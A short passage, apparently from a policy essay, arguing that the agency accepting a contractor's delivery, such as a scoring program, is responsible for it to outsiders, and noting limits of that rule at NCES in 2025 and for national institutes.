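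A rule that whoever accepts a delivery is responsible for it to outsiders would prevent most of this. If a contractor's scoring program is faulty, the agency that accepted it must correct the score and deal with the developer, who then has only one body to contact. The rule works only if the agency keeps the records and has enough experts to reject a bad delivery, so it would have helped little at NCES in the spring of 2025. It is also harder to apply to the national institutes, because each regulator would be responsible for a score based mostly on tasks it has never seen, and some may refuse.
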